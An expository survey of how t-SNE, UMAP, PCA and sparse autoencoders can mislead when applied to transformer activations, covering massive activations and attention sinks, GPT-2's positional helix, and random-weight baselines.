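Two earlier results establish that t-SNE shows clusters under suitable conditions. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017), Linderman and Steinerberger studied early exaggeration, the opening stage of t-SNE. They proved that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the map, down to a size that depends on how much affinity its points have with other clusters. They argued, but did not prove, that two clusters are extremely unlikely to shrink to the same spot.

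Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap by following the centre of each cluster. In their definition, a map fully shows the clusters if any two points in one cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from a point in another cluster. They proved that t-SNE very probably achieves this if the data meet three conditions:

- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.
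- Squared distances within cluster $\ell$ concentrate around a value $b_\ell$. None is below $b_\ell/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within $b_\ell$.
- Squared distances between two clusters are at least $1+\gamma\ln n$ times the larger of their $b$ values.

The conditions are less strict than they sound, because $\gamma$ can be small if the distances within each cluster are very similar. For Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although each cloud has a radius of about $\sqrt{d}$. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation of about 10 for clouds with a radius of about 100.

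Suppose two such clouds have their centres 40 apart. Points in the same cloud are typically 141.4 apart and points in different clouds 147.0, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.04. Yet the clouds do not overlap in practice, because their centres are 40 standard deviations apart along the line joining them. A t-SNE plot with two separate islands would correctly show two groups but misrepresent the relative distances.

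The guarantees are consistent with the existence of impostors because Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by its affinities. A dataset and its impostor have the same affinities, so the theorem applies to both.

Both proofs cover the map at the end of early exaggeration and assume settings other than the usual ones for large datasets. Li and Mossel found that the map changed considerably afterwards. They also tested 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions after removing a wide band around the equator, which left two caps. t-SNE separated the caps correctly but arranged the points within each cap no better than it had arranged points on the whole sphere.

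t-SNE may not show clusters that don't meet the conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments by Yang, Chen and Corander in which t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, did not faithfully show the known clusters in some real datasets. These datasets did not meet the separation condition of Arora and colleagues.

### Why the cancellation also helps

Suppose each data point is a signal $s_i$ plus independent noise of variance $v$ in each of $d$ coordinates. When $d$ is large, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the signal, so

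$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 \approx \lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 + 2dv.$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so t-SNE removes it whatever its size, leaving something close to the squared distance between the clean signals. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE plot looked broadly the same.

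PCA can often find two clouds like these, because the line between their centres is a single direction of high variance. It has more trouble with many groups. The centres of ten equally spaced, equally large groups span nine dimensions, and any two perpendicular directions within those dimensions hold only 2/9 (22%) of the variance between the centres. Arora and colleagues generated ten Gaussian clouds with centres half a radius apart and, like Coda and colleagues, found that only t-SNE separated them.

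The review by de Bodt and colleagues gives a real example, a set of Wikipedia paragraphs whose vectors were nearly all at similar distances from each other. PCA showed a fuzzy cloud without useful structure, while t-SNE showed many small clusters on recognisable subjects, including individual countries. The subjects of the paragraphs are independent evidence for these clusters, but the colours in the plot are not, because they came from clusters in a UMAP map of the same vectors.

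The noise term is only approximately constant. In 1,000 dimensions with $v=1$, it has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 89, and this variation does not cancel. t-SNE can show differences between the signal's squared distances if they are much larger than 89, but otherwise the map is mostly magnified noise.

Noise that is stronger for some points than for others adds $c_i + c_j$ to the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$, where $c_i$ depends on how noisy point $i$ is. In the affinities of point $i$, $c_i$ cancels but $c_j$ remains, so every point has too much affinity with the least noisy points. *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025) simulates 1,000 points from a circle and shows the least noisy ones becoming hubs that attract many others. t-SNE broke the circle into disconnected blobs, and correcting the distances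 for each point's noise restored it. *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise* (2020) proposes rescaling the affinity matrix so that every row and column has the same sum, which limits how much affinity a hub can receive.

Class means can have this kind of uneven noise, because a mean over 10 occurrences of a word is much noisier than one over 1,000. The means of frequent words could become hubs on a t-SNE plot for that reason alone. Averaging over the same number of occurrences for every word makes the noise more even.

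### One extra point

A single point can become a hub for the whole dataset. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

Two points in the same high-dimensional cloud are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. If the two clouds are close together compared with $\sqrt{d}$, and the mean of the whole dataset is added as a point, it becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. At a perplexity of 30, a point that spread the rest of its affinity evenly over the other 399 would give about 55% of it to the mean. The remaining 45% would be shared across both clusters, which weakens the attraction that holds each one together.

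At a perplexity of 1, each point has affinity only for its nearest neighbour. For example, two clusters with squared distances of 1 within each cluster and 3 between them have a silhouette score of 0.42. The squared distance from any point to the mean is slightly below 1, so adding the mean to the dataset makes it the nearest neighbour of every original point. Every affinity is then to or from the mean, as it would be if the original points were all equidistant, so t-SNE plots cannot distinguish the two cases.

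A researcher who adds the average activation to a t-SNE run as a landmark for locating clusters could destroy those clusters in the plot.

Bergam and colleagues found a similar effect in 2,225 BBC news articles on five subjects. They represented each article by 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa, a transformer language model. Adding 220 artificial points between the groups roughly halved the articles' silhouette score on the t-SNE map. In simulated data, a single added point disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could still distort UMAP's clusters.

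### Missing outliers

Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles, one for every two articles, did not weaken the clusters on the map. t-SNE placed the outliers within the overall layout, so a reader could not have told from the map how far away they were.

The affinities cause this as well. Each point's affinities to the others add up to 1, however far away the others are, so even the most isolated point has at least half the average share of the total affinity. If the map placed that point very far away, its share of the affinity in the map would be almost zero, and the mismatch would pull it back.

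Bergam and colleagues used this to derive a limit on how extreme an outlier can be in any t-SNE map. They measure an outlier by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. For large datasets, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on a finished map, even if it is a million in the data. In their experiments, it seldom exceeded 0.2.

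They also sampled 5,050 users from a financial dataset, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. But when there are many outliers, they can determine PCA's leading components and hide the structure of the other points.

### What no flat map can preserve

Some of these failures are specific to t-SNE, but every flat map has trouble preserving which points are neighbours. If a central point has 20 neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another, a faithful map would put all 20 within some distance $r$ of the centre and more than $r$ from each other. A flat disc of radius $r$ has room for only five such points.

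Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied this problem for any method and any pattern of neighbours. They require neighbours to be closer than $r$ on the map and all other pairs to be at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every neighbour relation from the map. For this case, they cite a 1989 theorem by Reiterman and colleagues that nearly all patterns on $n \ge 37$ points need at least $n/15$ dimensions, which is 20 dimensions for 300 points.

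If $\alpha$ is below 1, some non-neighbours may be closer than some neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues proved that nearly all patterns still need a number of dimensions that grows with $\log n$, even in curved or otherwise unusual spaces. Data with clear clusters still needs more dimensions, because the neighbour relations within each cluster have to fit too.

The logarithmic bound is weak for datasets of ordinary size. With $\alpha = 1$, it equals $(\log_2 n - 2)/6$, where dimension is measured so that the plane has a value of 3. The bound therefore rules out a flat map only when there are more than about a million points, and a smaller $\alpha$ raises that threshold.

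Both results also concern typical patterns among all possible ones, most of which look random. Snoeck and colleagues note that paths and cycles fit into a fixed number of dimensions. If activations form a clean loop, neither result rules out a two-dimensional map that shows it.

### Checking a t-SNE plot

A neighbour-preservation score measures how well a map keeps each point's surroundings. Let $N_k(x_i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ in the full space and $N_k(y_i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours on the map. The score is the average overlap:

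$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)|}{k}.$$

A random layout scores about $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 points. De Bodt and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best possible score for a given dataset, so there is no comparable figure for a good score. The correlation between distances on the map and distances in the full space measures the large-scale layout instead.

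A score averaged over a whole map can hide regions that the map represents badly. Lambert, Couplet and colleagues (2024), in *FUnc-SNE*, calculated both kinds of score for each point and used them to colour the maps. On an S-shaped surface, t-SNE preserved most local neighbourhoods but tore the surface, and the tears moved when the perplexity or the number of sampled points changed. When one half of the surface had a tenth as many points per unit area as the other, t-SNE shrank the sparser half and sometimes detached it.

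Rerunning t-SNE with different random starts and perplexities helps to identify such tears, because a gap that moves from run to run is probably a tear. Li and Mossel's map of 1,000 points from a circle had a gap, although the circle had none. In *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied maps from one line to another in the limit of very many points. They found one optimal smooth map and infinitely many maps with breaks that were equally good in a relaxed sense.

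None of these checks would distinguish an impostor from the original data. Each point has the same neighbours in both datasets, so their neighbour-preservation scores are identical. Their distance correlations would usually be similar too, because adding a constant to the squared distances does not change their correlation with anything else. For any given perplexity and starting layout, t-SNE produces the same map from both datasets.

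Exposing it requires measurements in the full space. The silhouette score of the original activations, or the ratio of the average distance between groups to the average distance within them, measures how strongly the points cluster. A low value does not rule out real groups, as the two clouds in 10,000 dimensions showed. A researcher with known labels can test for such groups by counting how often a point and its nearest neighbour in the full space share a label, and comparing that count with the one for shuffled labels. The labels should come from the rule that generated the inputs, not from clusters seen on the map.

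Without labels, simulated data can serve as a control. The researcher draws random points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and runs t-SNE on them with the same settings. A single Gaussian has no separate groups, so if its map shows islands like those in the map of the activations, the islands are not evidence of clusters.

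## Maps of GPT-2 and Llama: position, the first token and vector length

In many language models, the first token's activation vector is far longer than those of later tokens, so a PCA plot of the raw activations may show little more than one distant point and a cluster of all the others. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) faced this problem in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, which maps the activations of GPT-2 (OpenAI) and Llama (Meta). They found several clear patterns, but what their maps show depends on which vectors they included and how they rescaled them.

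### Recording the activations

GPT-2 received 128 passages of 1,024 tokens and Llama 7B received 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, all from books published before 1919. The researchers call the first model GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but they number its layers from 0 to 11, which matches the smallest GPT-2.

In each layer, they recorded six vectors per token. Three come from the attention part: its input after normalisation (which rescales the vector to a standard length), its output, and the residual stream after that output is added. The other three are the same vectors for the MLP part. For most maps, they used only the middle layers, 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 of Llama's 0 to 31, though they call these boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

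They ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place. PCA then finds the eigenvectors of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top = C + \bar{x}\bar{x}^\top,$$

which is the covariance matrix plus a term for the mean. If all the vectors share a large offset from the origin, the first component points roughly along that offset, even if the vectors hardly differ in that direction.

| Finding | PCA | UMAP |
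|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP outputs occupy separate regions in both models | Yes | Yes |
| Activations shift steadily from layer to layer in both models | Yes | Not shown |
| Positions in GPT-2 form a helix | Yes | Not shown |
| Positions in Llama form a tail and a cloud | Yes | Not shown |

The researchers left UMAP out of the position maps because it does not reliably preserve geometric shapes. They measured the length of the first token's activation directly, so their finding that it is very long does not depend on either projection method.

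### How one long vector takes over PCA

Suppose 99 points in ten dimensions have uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A 100th point lies on the first axis, 100 units from their centre.

1. The far point moves the overall mean to 100/100 = 1 on the first axis.
2. Around this new mean, the 99 points have an average squared deviation of 2 on the first axis, and the far point has one of 99². The variance is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 9,801 = 99.99.
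3. On each of the other nine axes, the variance is 0.99.
4. The first component therefore explains 99.99/108.9, or 91.8%, of the variance.

On the plot, the far point is at 99 and nearly all the others are between −4 and 2, so any pattern among them is confined to about 6% of the plot's width.

One point at a large distance $D$ from $n-1$ others adds about $D^2/n$ to the variance along its direction. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that two coordinates of the first token's activation in LLaMA2-7B, a later Llama model, averaged 2,557 and −1,507, which makes the vector about 2,970 long. By a rough estimate, this token would add about 4,300 to the variance in a passage of 2,048 tokens. The ordinary coordinates sampled in the paper had standard deviations of at most 0.6, so all 4,096 coordinates together might have a variance of 1,500. The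 first token would then account for about three quarters of the total variance.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues use "massive activation" for a coordinate whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short sentence are massive activations. They always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30.

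These tokens are also attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. At every position, an attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads put most of that weight on the first token.

The model's accuracy depends on the extreme values, although they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left accuracy unchanged, so the values work like built-in constants.

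Ning and colleagues fed Llama each token in its vocabulary as a single-token input and found that the vast majority, not just the special token that normally opens a text, produced a long vector. This puzzled them because Llama has no positional embeddings. Its rotary encoding rotates vectors inside the attention heads by an angle that depends on position and adds nothing to the residual stream.

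Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, offer an explanation for the first token's extreme values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention multiplies its vector by the same matrix in every text. This turns the vector towards a direction that an early MLP strongly amplifies. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme values when placed first. One or a few layers near the end of the model cancel these values by adding values of the opposite sign.

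Normalisation makes the long vectors useful as attention sinks. It divides each vector by its length, which for these vectors depends almost entirely on a few extreme coordinates. The other coordinates shrink to nearly zero, so all tokens with long vectors end up with almost the same normalised vector. An attention head can learn to send its spare attention to this fixed target.

Attention sinks can occur without extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a normalisation step after each part reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, but barely changed their measure of attention sinks, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. A plot without a distant first token is therefore poor evidence that a model has no attention sinks.

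*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the extreme values to the MLP of one layer, but researchers still disagree about how the MLP produces them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single input coordinate switches them on, and argues that an explanation from earlier that year works for only a few models.

### Outlier coordinates

A single coordinate can dominate PCA, just as a single point can. If one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 30 and the others each have a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for 900/1,667, or 54%, of the total variance. The first component is then almost identical to that coordinate.

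In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2 and three other transformers. These were one to five coordinates that dominated both the distances between activations and their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. After removing three coordinates from GPT-2's final layer, they found that the new similarities explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones.

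Rogue dimensions and massive activations overlap, since the rogue coordinates respond strongly to the first token and to full stops. But dropping those tokens doesn't remove every outlier coordinate. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found ten coordinates that were large at many tokens, and none of them was 1415 or 2533, where the massive activations occur.

A coordinate's size doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero, and the models' predictions barely changed. The LLaMA2-7B result may differ because many attention layers still use the extreme values after layer 2, whereas no layers follow the final one.

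### What each preparation step does

The example with 100 points shows how the usual remedies differ. In the unit-length row, the directions of the 99 ordinary points are assumed to be evenly spread.

| Preparation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Drop the far point | 10% |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | 10.9% |
| Standardise, with the far point on one axis | 10% |
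| Standardise, with the far point equally far along all ten axes | 91.8% |

Ning and colleagues dropped the first token from most of their maps, which leaves the other vectors unchanged. In models where the first full stop can be just as extreme, such as LLaMA2-7B, checking the length of every vector is safer than relying on position.

Scaling to unit length puts all the vectors on a sphere, where no two can be more than 2 apart. For the residual stream, this resembles the model's own normalisation, so the map is closer to what the next part of the layer receives. Scaling also makes comparisons between layers fairer. Ning and colleagues found that vectors grow longer with depth, and that later layers dominated the plot without rescaling. However, the scaled map no longer shows length, and a vector close to zero can point in a meaningless direction.

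Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This reduces the influence of massive activations because they lie along a few coordinates, but it fails if an extreme vector is spread across many coordinates. It also distorts the data. In the example with the far point on one axis, that point is still 9.9 standard deviations from the mean, while the other 99 points have a tenth of their original spread along that axis.

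Timkey and van Schijndel tested such steps against people's ratings of word-pair similarity, which don't depend on the projection. Standardising improved the match with these ratings most consistently. Subtracting the mean alone did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates still had very high variance. Removing the first seven principal components also failed in GPT-2's final layer.

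The researcher must also decide whether to fit PCA to each layer separately or to all layers together. A joint fit gives every layer the same axes, but differences between layers can hide the patterns within them. Suppose two layers contribute equal numbers of points, each layer has variance 1 in ten directions, and their means are 20 apart along one of those directions. The variance along the line between the means is then 1 + 20²/4 = 101, or 92% of the total, so the first component mostly shows which layer a point came from. Separate fits show more of each layer's own structure, but their axes differ, so a point that moves between two plots may not have moved in the model.

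### Attention and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues believe they were the first to report that attention and MLP outputs occupy separate regions across the middle layers. The separation appears in their PCA maps whether or not the vectors are scaled to unit length. They fitted PCA to individual outputs but plotted averages over passages, which hide the scatter. The separation also appears in their UMAP maps, which show individual outputs, so averaging alone cannot explain it. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and used it to place another 500,000, comparing vectors by direction and ignoring length.

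In the ICLR Blogposts version of the study, the researchers reran UMAP and found the separation every time, but in some runs a few outliers squeezed the rest of the Llama map into a small area. Vector length could not be the cause, because UMAP compared only directions. In two passages the researchers examined by hand, the outliers came from punctuation and formatting tokens. UMAP placed outliers from the two passages almost on top of each other, although one pair the researchers compared had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

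PCA does not always separate groups this clearly. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, a blog post about an older transformer, maps the same set of roughly 30,000 token embeddings with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Number tokens form a tuft on the edge of the PCA cloud but distinct clusters in the other two maps. The attention and MLP outputs separate even under PCA, so the difference between them must be large compared with much of the other variation.

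Attention sinks could be part of the reason. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to a layer's attention output at every position. PCA without centring would keep this shared offset, which could separate attention outputs from MLP outputs even if the parts that vary with the text overlapped. Subtracting the mean attention output and the mean MLP output in each layer before fitting would show whether the parts that vary with the text differ too.

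### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 learns a separate embedding for each of its 1,024 positions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on these embeddings and found a helix. In the smallest GPT-2, three components explained 90% of the variance. Yedidia left out position 0 because it was always an outlier. The helix was clear in all but the largest of nine GPT-2 models.

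Ning and colleagues found the same shape in the residual stream of the middle layers. They averaged over all passages and layers before fitting PCA, which removes most of the variation due to the text. The map therefore shows that activations vary regularly with position, but not how much position contributes to any one activation. The pattern was clear in all 15 pairings of the first six components, so it extends beyond three dimensions.

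PCA produces smooth curves from any continuous sequence, so the plot alone does not establish the helix. The 90% of variance explained by three components is also weak evidence, because three components explain 83% in a long random walk. An earlier observation cited by Yedidia is more convincing. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of two positions rises and falls periodically with the distance between them. This pattern exists in the full embedding space, and a random walk would not produce it.

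The first positions affect this map too. Yedidia saw the helix fray at its early end in OpenAI's models. Leaving out the first 100 positions removed the fraying and raised the variance explained. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the positional embeddings vary only moderately after that point, which may help explain why scaling to unit length made almost no difference to Ning and colleagues' helix.

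Commenters on Yedidia's post suggest that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens, because the same rotation and shift takes any position to the one $N$ places earlier. They also suggest that a straight line would allow this but would need very long vectors to keep 1,024 positions apart, and that normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. They report no tests of either suggestion on the model.

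### The tail and cloud in Llama

For Llama, the same procedure gave a long tail of early positions joined to a dense cloud of later positions. The pattern appeared only in the leading components, which suggests that it has fewer dimensions than GPT-2's helix.

Rotary encoding may contribute to the shape, but Ning and colleagues point out that attention could also produce it as the number of earlier tokens grows. If a head averages all the tokens so far, the tenth token enters the average with a weight of 1/10 and the thousandth with only 1/1,000, so the output changes quickly at first and then settles. The map would then show a tail and a cloud even if the model had no information about position. The researchers conclude that the maps alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

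### Layer-by-layer paths under PCA and an autoencoder

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B through its 32 layers. They recorded it before the attention part and before the MLP part of each layer, so each text gave a path of 64 points. They used only the last token of each text, which avoided the long vector at the first token.

They drew the paths using PCA, centred and fitted jointly to all layers, and separately using an autoencoder, a neural network that they trained to compress each vector of 4,096 numbers into two and then reconstruct the original. An autoencoder with only linear steps could at best find the same plane as PCA, but nonlinear steps allow it to fit a curved surface. Both methods minimise squared error, so long vectors influence them most.

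The average path was curved under both PCA and the autoencoder. On the autoencoder's map, it straightened with depth and the steps between layers grew longer. Seeing the curve with both methods makes it less likely that PCA alone produced it. However, a continuous path could look curved under either method, and the researchers did not compare the maps with random walks.

They also infer that early layers spread their variance over more dimensions than later ones, because the joint PCA explained less of the variance in early layers. The joint fit may partly explain this difference, since activations grew larger with depth and later layers therefore had more influence on the components. Comparing the effective rank of each layer would avoid this problem.

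Fernando and Guitchounts then tested what happens when an activation leaves its usual path. They chose points on a grid in the PCA plane, converted each one into a full vector, and inserted it at a particular layer. After insertions at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path tended to return towards its normal course, which they interpret as self-correction. After insertions at layer 0, it often ended far away, and at layer 31 there were almost no layers left for it to return.

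The test used a single prompt and rather unnatural activations. A point in the plane specifies only two components, and the conversion set the rest to their averages, which erased most of the vector's information about the text. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest swapping in activations from other texts instead, which would show whether the model also returns from states it reaches in normal use.

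## Transformers with random weights

Even when a pattern is present in a model's activations and not just in the projection, the model may not have learned it. An untrained model, whose weights are random, also produces structured activations from text. Running the same analysis on an untrained model shows how much of the pattern would be there without training.

### What an untrained model's activations contain

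Before training, each token's embedding is a random vector, but it is the same vector each time the token occurs, so a map of an untrained model's activations can show a separate cluster for each common word. In models with position embeddings, activations can also cluster by position for the same reason. Attention with random weights tends to weight the earlier tokens fairly evenly, so each activation also contains something like an average of the text so far. Passages on the same subject have similar averages because they share many words.

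Random layers largely preserve this structure. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and let $u$ be the difference between two input activations. The ratio $\lVert Wu\rVert^2/\lVert u\rVert^2$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/d}$. With 1,024 coordinates, the squared distance between two activations typically changes by about 4%, so a cluster or loop in the input remains in the output. The nonlinear steps in a real transformer distort distances more, but identical inputs still give identical outputs.

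If a pattern looks the same in a pretrained and an untrained model, there is no reason to attribute it to learning, although the pretrained model may still use it. If only the pretrained model shows the pattern, training caused the difference, perhaps just by changing something as simple as the size of the weights.

The helix in the map of GPT-2's position embeddings must come from training, because the embeddings start as independent random vectors. The tail of early positions in Llama's map could arise because attention averages over more tokens at each later position. This averaging also happens with random weights, so an untrained Llama might well show the same tail.

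### Random inner layers with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) investigated how much a transformer can do if its inner layers are never trained. They gave GPT-2-style models random weights, froze the attention and MLP parts, and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a prediction. They call these models random transformers. For one task, they trained about 204,000 parameters and left 25.2 million at their random values.

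Four of the tasks were algorithmic:

- adding two numbers modulo 199, with 5% of the sums held back for testing
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- finding the value that followed a given marker in a list of up to 30 marker-value pairs
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced

In a fifth task, the models had to memorise a random value for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. The sixth was language modelling on simple children's stories.

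The table gives median accuracies and the median share of variance in the first ten principal components after the last layer. The models were 1,024 coordinates wide for the first four tasks, 128 for memorisation and 512 for language modelling.

| Task | Accuracy, fully trained | Accuracy, random transformer | Variance in ten components, fully trained | Variance in ten components, random transformer |
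|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 13.8% | 44.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 63.5% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 100% | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 98.2% | 80.9% |
| Memorisation | 80.5% | 4.5% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Language modelling | – | – | 17.6% | 31.7% |

The random transformers solved all four algorithmic tasks, but only when they were wide enough. At a width of 16, their accuracy on addition modulo 199 fell to 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained model. The embeddings also had to be trainable. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding matrix, accuracy on new sums was 0.4%.

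In language modelling, a random transformer of width 512 generated largely grammatical but rambling stories. Its prediction loss was 2.64, about the same as that of a fully trained model of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. Ten principal components held 30% to 32% of the variance in its activations after each of the four layers, a higher share than in the fully trained model, where it fell from 27% after the first layer to 18% after the last.

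### Why low dimension is poor evidence of learning

If the variance were spread evenly, ten components would hold 1% of it in a model of width 1,024 and 2% in one of width 512. The share is far higher in every model in the table, but there is no consistent difference between models with learned inner layers and those with random ones. A high share of variance in a few components, or a low effective rank, therefore doesn't indicate that the layers have learned anything.

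One reason is that the tasks need few dimensions. A string of parentheses is balanced if the running count of opening minus closing parentheses never falls below zero and ends at zero, so a model only needs to track a few quantities. For addition modulo 199, Zhong and Andreas describe a solution in at most six dimensions. They argue that training the embeddings steers the activations into a small subspace where the random layers already perform the right computation. When they trained random transformers of width 512 to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply once the target's width exceeded about 12.

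Word frequencies alone can also concentrate the variance. Suppose ten equally common tokens make up 25% of a text, and thousands of rare tokens make up the rest. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular random vectors of equal length, each common token's direction holds a share of the variance roughly equal to the token's frequency. Ten principal components then hold about a quarter of the embeddings' variance before training.

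A recognisable shape in a layer's activations doesn't show that the earlier layers learned anything either. In the random transformers that learned addition modulo 199, the number embeddings formed a circle on the first and third principal components, as they do in fully trained models. Training produced this circle only in the embeddings, so it could appear in a later layer's activations even if the layers in between had learned nothing.

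### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Methods designed to find meaningful directions can also give misleading results on random models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names this problem after a neuroscience experiment in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Several methods for explaining neural networks give similarly plausible results for networks with random weights.

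The best-studied example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$, called a latent, has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the latents to zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder can have many more directions than coordinates, and the directions can be at any angle to one another. It uses only a few of them for each activation. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept.

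Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their autoencoders had 64 latents per coordinate, with 32 active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What it keeps from the pretrained model |
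|---|---|
| Pretrained | Everything |
| Step 0 | Nothing except the architecture, since these are the weights from before training |
| Re-randomised, with new embeddings | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, with the old embeddings | The same, plus the trained embeddings and unembeddings |
| Noise control | All the weights after the embeddings, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

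To score the latents, they used the language model Llama 3.1 70B. It read passages in which a latent was active and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the pretrained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The pretrained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

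The latents themselves differed between the random and pretrained models. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent, which is low if the latent responds to only a few tokens. In the random versions, entropy tended to be low at every depth. For instance, one latent in the sixteenth layer of the step-0 model responded to "Fest" in the names of festivals. In the pretrained model, entropy rose with depth, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still had explanations that scored well.

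Autoencoders find so much structure in random layers because these layers can carry sparse structure through from their input. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse coefficients $z$ the same. In small simulations, random MLPs even made some inputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the sparsity of language itself matters more.

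They conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. They do not rule out that autoencoders find more in pretrained models than in random ones. They recommend random baselines and better measures of how abstract the latents are.

### Replies and a measure that separates the models

In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters accepted the results but mostly attributed them to the scoring. Latents that respond to one word are the easiest to explain, and an autoencoder trained on a random model finds many of them. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a language model is given an explanation of a latent and 14 passages, ten of them random, and has to pick out the passages that activate the latent. If the explanation is "the word *trainers*", the model can look for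 that word with almost no understanding of the passages.

One commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token latents there too, but could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. The commenter said that a latent for position, for example, would not appear in an autoencoder trained on a random transformer.

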